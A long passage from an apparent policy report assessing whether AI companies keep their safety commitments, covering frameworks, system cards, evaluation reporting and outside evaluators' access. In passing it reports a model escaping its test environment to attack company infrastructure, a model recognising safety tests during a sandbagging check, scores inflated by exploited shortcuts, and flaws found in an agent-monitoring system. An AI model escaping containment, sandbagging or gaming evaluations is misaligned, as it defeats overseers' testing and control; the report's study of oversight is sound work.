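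OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The average across all the companies assessed was 53 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 per cent, while other companies averaged 41. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. The two comparisons largely overlap because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average, so signing early seems to have mattered little by itself. Forum membership may not explain the higher scores either, since members can also afford more staff to write and publish safety documents.

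Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent. Eleven of them scored 0, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme against theft by insiders. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but that can't be right, because if eleven companies scored 0 and none got full marks, the average could be at most 21 per cent.) Rewards for reporting flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34 per cent, with eight companies scoring 0.

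A zero for weight security is much weaker evidence that a company does nothing than a zero for rewards. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about their security but hardly any reason to hide a reward, since a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all companies have a programme against insider theft, but only one in five of those mentions it publicly. Then 44 per cent of the companies that don't mention a programme have one. If half of all companies also offer rewards, and 95 per cent of those advertise them, then only about 5 per cent of the companies that don't advertise a reward offer one.

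The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling sound and images, overstates what companies did, because those that make no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues made no similar allowance on protecting model weights, although they say that commitment may not suit companies that hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect.

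Some promises were too vague to test well. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because companies might have done many of these things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it.

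The commitments remained in place after President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Since then, companies have made some progress on sharing information. In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum reported that members had shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the forum did not say which companies were involved or what kinds of incident they shared. The institute also found from OpenAI's survey answers that the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

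Most companies' frameworks now also describe security for model weights. Outsiders can confirm that more of these arrangements exist than before, but still can't tell how well they work.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

One part of the 2024 Seoul pledge is much easier to check than the rest, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework. A signatory that has not published one has broken that promise, however careful it may be in private.

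The deadline for fulfilling the pledge was the summit in France on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten although both had published frameworks, xAI's still in draft.

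The table gives the position of all twenty signatories, based on METR's list and the Future of Life Institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai signed as Zhipu AI.

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the pledge | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Draft by the deadline, final version six months later | xAI |
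| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework on METR's list | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Still no framework in June 2026 | Mistral AI, Z.ai |

Nine companies published their first framework after the pledge, so the pledge prompted at most nine frameworks. Some of those companies would probably have written one anyway. All the leading American developers now have a framework, and the signatories without one are mostly smaller or less advanced.

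DeepSeek never joined the pledge, but *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that it published a risk management policy around the start of December 2026. The policy sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models.

MiniMax did join, and its case shows how the lack of a framework makes a company's decisions harder for outsiders to judge. In tests of its new model M4, MiniMax found that the model could chain vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. The company then restricted some abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. That may have been responsible, but if MiniMax set no threshold in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the restrictions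 were strong enough or whether the company would do the same next time.

Signatories also agreed to report on how they carry out their promises. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented most of the policies, processes and safeguards in its framework. The institute lists Meta in the same category and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. An answer like Anthropic's is a first step, but it is the company's assessment of itself.

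Some promises are worded so loosely that even an inspector with full access would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI promises to work with outside testers on dangerous capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible", so it is hard to think of a release that would clearly break the promise.

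### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders also depend on companies to publish a model card when they release each model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 but did not publish its model card until 20 August, so subscribers used the model for six weeks before they could read any warnings in the card.

A company can also publish a card and leave out part of what it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation also concerns California's AI safety law.

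Other promises have no deadline. In its current framework, Meta commits to publishing a model spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. The spec is meant to cover whether a model accepts being shut down and whether it seeks power over people. Meta has also promised to publish test results showing how well its models follow the spec. The Future of Life Institute had found no detailed spec by June 2026. Meta hadn't yet broken its promise, and with no deadline it could put off publishing for years without breaking it.

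Chinese companies usually don't publish safety results for the specific models they release. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, citing Reuters. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

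Most of the 857 releases broke no promise of this kind, because the count starts three years before the Seoul pledge and only two of the nine companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, signed it. The companies may also have run tests privately. Still, someone choosing among these models on launch day could find a published safety result for about one in a hundred of them.

Most of the evidence in system cards comes from the developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who ran 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that the developers ran 68 per cent of them. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the developers helped to fund some of those evaluators.

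### Three reports and a checklist

A company can publish a system card on time and still disclose too little for readers to judge its tests. STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, lists what a report should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published all three reports before the standard existed, so they broke no promise by falling short of it.

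The checklist has 28 criteria, or 23 after choosing between alternatives such as human and automatic grading. A report should, for example, give the number of questions, explain how testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, and compare the result with human experts. Usually two of the three researchers scored each test independently, and then all three discussed disagreements and invited the companies to object. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting.

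OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. As with the frameworks, companies could improve a lot by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight were fully met by one or more.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a test of solving virology laboratory problems, using a format with a single correct answer, so there seemed to be no progress. The test's makers at SecureBio later gave both models their recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI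 could not have followed it, but the simpler format did not show a real improvement in a dangerous ability.

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and about level on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Readers of the original chart could see that the model was somewhat better than the last one, but not that it could match specialists.

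Anthropic included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but published no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most for accountability. If a company doesn't say which results would have shown that a model had crossed a threshold, critics can't show that it drew the wrong conclusion from its results.

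Missing details about testing methods can matter just as much. In its only test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. A developer can truthfully report either score, but a reader who sees only the first will badly underestimate the model.

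Three reports from one spring can't represent the industry, and the companies have since replaced all three models several times. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### What companies did about outside findings

All these audits concern what companies publish on their own initiative. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, examines what happens after outsiders find a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

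The researchers classified 211 of these findings, a minority, as adverse, meaning that testing had revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. They used the companies' own frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. Published frameworks can help outsiders in this way because a company has little basis for objecting to being judged by its own list of dangers.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent).

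The study counted companies as not responding to 154 of the 179 problems that outsiders found, or 86 per cent, but companies may have fixed some of these. A company that fixed a problem without telling anyone counts as not responding. So does one that announced a new filter without mentioning who had shown that it was needed. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the other 77 would be 43 per cent of the 179. If they quietly fixed nine in ten, the rest would be about 9 per cent. We can't tell from the study which figure is closer to the truth.

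Companies have reasons to fix problems quietly. A detailed description of a fix may help attackers bypass it, and admitting that a product was dangerous may lead to a lawsuit. Some findings were also recent, so a company named in an August 2026 report had at most about three and a half months to respond before the study appeared.

In the other 25 cases, the company announced a suitable measure and gave credit for the finding, but that doesn't prove the measure worked. The share of problems that remained could therefore be even higher than 86 per cent.

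The figure is better evidence about accountability than about safety, because Bovens's definition of accountability requires a company to explain itself to somebody. A silent fix may protect the public, but the evaluator doesn't know whether to test again and other developers learn nothing. Even as a measure of accountability, 86 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the study counts only mitigations. A company that publicly gave good reasons for thinking a finding was mistaken would have properly accounted for its conduct, but its answer would not count.

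Governments did not do much with the findings either. The researchers documented some use in policy of 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one case involved binding action. This may be an undercount, because laws take years and officials may use a finding without citing it. Still, if neither the company nor a government has to respond, an evaluator can do little more than publish the report.

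The Belfer Center study contrasts this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where established bodies oversee companies. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A simple version would require the company to reply by a fixed date, saying what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. The company could keep the technical details confidential and let the evaluator confirm the repair. Researchers could then also count the fixes that companies make without announcing them.

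### Poor disclosure or poor conduct

These audits differ in design, but all depend on what an outsider can see. The last column of the table gives the innocent explanation for a bad result.

| Audit | Standard | Evidence | A bad result could also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | The company did it but published no proof |
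| METR's list | Seoul pledge to publish a framework | Published frameworks | Nothing; publication was the promise |
| Reed and colleagues | STREAM, which no company had promised to follow | Three model reports | The company tested well but described it briefly |
| Belfer Center | Hazards as defined in companies' frameworks | Public responses to findings | The company fixed the problem silently |

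METR's list is therefore the strongest evidence of a broken promise, but that promise was the least demanding. Public silence proves least about the promises that matter most for safety, such as protecting model weights from theft and fixing dangerous faults.

Audits of this kind can also be unfair to open companies. A developer that lets outsiders test its models thoroughly will collect more adverse findings than one that keeps them out, and MiniMax's disclosure about M4 makes the company look more alarming than a rival that ran no such test. If companies rank lower for being open, they will learn to publish less. The White House study has the opposite bias because it gives points for documents, so a company that is good at producing them may score higher than it deserves.

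Outsiders can partly tell whether a company is withholding information for security or hiding a broken promise by asking for information it could disclose safely. For example, a company can confirm that it has a programme against insider theft without helping a thief, as Anthropic has done. A company that refuses to answer such a question deserves more suspicion than one that declines to describe its security measures in detail. Checking more than this requires someone with access to the company's internal information.

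### One broken promise in detail

Mistral, a French company, signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 but had published no framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Its case is useful for the four-part test of accountability because anyone can establish the facts without inside access.

Mistral had made a clear, public pledge to publish a safety framework before a summit in its own country. The pledge allowed signatories to change their approach if they explained why.

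The process failed with Mistral, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral might have a reasonable defence, for instance that its models are too far behind the most advanced ones to pose severe risks. If so, it could make that case in a few pages, and others could then check whether it was true and remained true as the models improved.

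Several outside groups noticed the lapse. The Midas Project named Mistral in its report nine days after the deadline, METR listed the company among the signatories without a framework, and the Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that it publish one. None of them could compel Mistral to respond. The British government, as a sponsor of the pledge, was better placed to ask for a response. But it last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, when it added more signatories. The page does not record which companies kept their word.

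The consequences for Mistral were bad marks and some bad publicity. Axios named it among the three companies that failed the institute's index. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a regulator may eventually ask the questions it didn't answer for the institute.

Z.ai broke the same promise, but the institute's reviewers ranked it well above Mistral, partly for safety work unrelated to the pledge. Z.ai also answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

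## What evaluators and employees with inside access report

Anyone can confirm that Mistral published no framework, but only people who see a company's internal results can find out whether its filters worked last month or what its unreleased models can do. Those people are employees and the few outside evaluators to whom companies give access.

People who graded Anthropic's policy from public documents had no way of knowing about an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that safeguard one of the policy's firmer promises. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier either, and disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report, according to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its past rating of the danger from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

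### What access adds to a test

In June 2026 METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mainly from outside the company, through the kind of API that customers use. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, so METR could not determine the limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't carry out research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably on its own.

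For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests, but these only supplemented the company's material. METR had far more information than in June, but relied on Anthropic's word for more of it.

Some evaluators can also read a model's reasoning as it works. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test when a high score might block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52 per cent of these cases its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was in a safety test, compared with none in the control cases. With the scores alone, Apollo would have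 had no reason to be cautious about the result.

Evaluators have also found weaknesses in systems that customers never use. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system it was using up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, so the public has no independent evidence of the fix.

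### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-judged answers to such surveys.

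METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic had therefore been right about the risk, but its report had not shown this, and some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report as a result of the review.

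METR reviewed two sections of the August report that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the risk that models pursue their own goals, a risk Anthropic had just re-rated from "very low" to "low". The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

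In the second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Evaluators with access to the private report could see that Anthropic was less certain there than in public. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor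 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for automated research at a doubling of the overall pace of progress. "Less than two" therefore suggests that the threshold was not met, while "roughly two" suggests a need to check. Anthropic's public wording was not false, but readers could not have discovered this difference from the published text.

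METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

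The index covers tasks with clear answers, so these figures can't be compared directly with the policy's threshold. But they suggest that a threshold of two is very hard to apply, even for evaluators with access to the company's data. METR called the risk low because it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although some researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

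### What the evaluators could not publish

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on this assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

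Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

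METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. This is probably the most worrying detail in the assessment, because the check would have tested the company's priorities against how it uses an expensive resource.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had set a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that evaluators should publish enough for readers to form their own view, so that outsiders only have to trust them not to lie and don't have to trust their scientific judgement. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of a security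 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Anthropic assessment falls far short of it because most of its best evidence is missing.

### Six evaluators with company laptops

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic has given its six members equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

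*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information. The table compares these terms with those of METR's other work on Anthropic that autumn.

| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
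| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days of testing | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final wording |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data, the private risk report, about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |
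| Embedded team, from October | Internal tools and systems, with access like an employee's | No veto; can require some redactions |

Removing Anthropic's veto is an improvement, even though Anthropic didn't use it against Jurkovic and colleagues. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and a company blocks four in five of the critical ones. Five in six published reviews will then be favourable, and readers won't know that any are missing. A redaction does less harm if the evaluator can disclose it, because readers then know that something was removed.

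METR says it runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies or employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it large amounts of free computing credit. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet that standard, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and a damning report on a leading supplier would be bad for that business. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

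Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a role with the company and declined its job offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the work.

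METR does not appear to have softened its published findings out of friendship. It rejected the evidence in the February report, doubted that Anthropic's models were still below a threshold, and publicised the redactions. Gyges's argument about power is stronger. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

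METR's precautions against leaks are sensible, but they also leave few colleagues able to spot a mistake in an evaluation. In its account of how it protects confidential information, METR says that when a company gives it access to an unreleased model, only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's output, and other staff know the model by a codename such as "playful-panda".

### Whether other companies have followed

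Other developers have given outside evaluators access for limited periods. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The pilot covered four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI has since hosted the three-week exercise on its monitoring. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, a much looser commitment than permanent access.

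A company that invites evaluators in for three weeks can choose which weeks they see. Evaluators with permanent access can also see how the company behaves when a release is late or a test goes badly, and can ask why somebody has changed a plan. This makes companies more uncomfortable granting permanent access, so whether they grant it will be a fair test of Amodei's idea of a race to the top.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

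Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, who need to know that they are free to answer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals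 had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator regularly handles sensitive information, and could break a rule about it while trying to do the job well. To decide who is right, an outsider would have to know what the three shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share. Whoever is right, employees who have to answer an evaluator's questions now have a reason to say less.

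Companies could reduce that fear by listing in writing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within the list. Internal whistleblowing channels such as Anthropic's don't solve this problem, because complaints made through them go only to the company.

Employees who speak publicly aren't a random sample. Staff with shares in a company stand to lose money if they damage it, and people who have left after a quarrel want to defend themselves. An evaluator can partly correct for this by choosing whom to interview and asking everyone the same questions, but only if people who disagree with their employer expect to still have a job afterwards.

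### From evaluators to auditors

In January 2026, before most of these arrangements existed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more formal system, in which outside experts would verify developers' claims about safety and security using secure access to confidential information. Auditors would also judge a company's practice against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would look at the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions and the models that only its staff use. Some of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo, which could gain from more demand for audits.

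Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels by how much trust they deserve. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The best audits in January reached this level, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI generally. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess the company more broadly. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers aim for this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

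METR's autumn work at Anthropic involved more access than the first level, but it is hard to call it a full example of the second. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see, among other things, how computing power is allocated, a check that Anthropic dropped. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. A new body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

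Audit findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. METR's review of the July models shows why, because it appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it referred to, and METR had tested Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no settled method exists for measuring the danger. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish what they find, so that the industry can develop standards worth auditing. This objection is strong for loss of control, but weaker for promises that are already specific enough for auditors to start checking now, such as a risk report every few months or a filter at least as good as an earlier one.

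OpenAI's May playbook is mostly about measurement. The company wants evaluators to state what claim a test supports, how much computing they used and how they checked for cheating. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut this to about 6 after removing results that the model had got by exploiting shortcuts. In a British government test of hacking ability, a tenfold increase in the model's computing budget improved results by up to 59 per cent. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding tool, so that they don't underestimate the models' abilities.

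This is good advice, and a company that wanted to look harmless would not give it. But OpenAI doesn't say in the playbook who may publish what, or whether outsiders should check that the company follows its framework. Executives could ignore the results of better model measurements, and the measurements would not show it.

Checking conduct of that sort requires people with inside access, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that they can do it usefully. They can catch a weak survey or a public estimate that sounds more confident than the private one, but they cannot make Anthropic treat a threshold as crossed or finish a check it has dropped. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted with some regret that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. Brundage and colleagues would send the unredacted audit to the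 company's board and in some cases to a regulator, which would give evidence the public cannot see to people who can act on it.

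## Decisions in which a framework was put to the test

Evaluators can warn that a model is dangerous, but executives decide whether to hold it back, and holding it back costs money. A framework's effect should be easiest to see in those decisions. It has made a difference only if the company acted differently than it would have without the framework.

A framework probably mattered if the company followed its terms, sacrificed something significant to do so, and had no other strong reason to act. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A company may restrict a model because a government has ordered it to, because its lawyers expect claims for damages, because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everybody, or because it wants good publicity for being cautious. A company whose model has just broken into somebody else's computers will respond regardless of its framework's terms.

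### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. The policy then in force required Anthropic either to make the case that a new model was far enough below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons or to apply the stronger safeguards. It could not make that case for Opus 4, but it had not established that the model was over the threshold either, so it described the move as a precaution.

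The decision therefore followed the framework's text, but the burden it placed on Anthropic is hard to measure. The release went ahead, so the burden was mainly the work of building and running the filters, along with complaints about false alarms. Anthropic had also made compliance easier eight days earlier by narrowing its security standard.

Anthropic might have added filters without any policy, because no company wants to help somebody make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions at almost the same time. In June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology, it described how it would strengthen safeguards and expand testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites this as an example of its framework guiding the company. The framework may have had that effect, but the two companies, whose policies differed, could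 also have been reacting to the same jump in model capabilities.

The timing suggests that the framework helped. Filters like these take a lot of preparation, so Anthropic had to start before anyone knew which model would need them, and a published threshold gave its staff a reason to do so. Karnofsky believes the filters would have been less robust without the policy, which fits this account, though he is not a neutral source. Anthropic carried out the decision imperfectly, as the eleven-month gap in the classifiers later showed.

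### The Mythos restrictions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and declined to make it generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers found them.

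Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy alone would have allowed Anthropic to sell the model. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had introduced version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer listed cyber operations among the dangers it covered. For the dangers still on the list, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

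The policy did require that when Anthropic released a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. Anthropic published this discussion on the day it announced the model. But many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the partner programme. Whether Anthropic published late depends on whether giving a model to selected outside companies counts as releasing it, and a company that decides such questions itself is unlikely to conclude that it was late.

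The restriction was costly. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, since a company normally charges more for its model than it spends on computing. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, and nobody outside the company knows how much revenue those sales would have produced.

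Anthropic also benefited commercially. Some of the world's largest technology companies tried the model, and once their credits ran out they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. These prices suggest the model is expensive to run, so a shortage of computing capacity might have limited a general launch anyway, though Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason. The danger is enough to explain why there was no general launch, because a company that sold such a tool to anyone would soon have faced angry victims and probably lawsuits.

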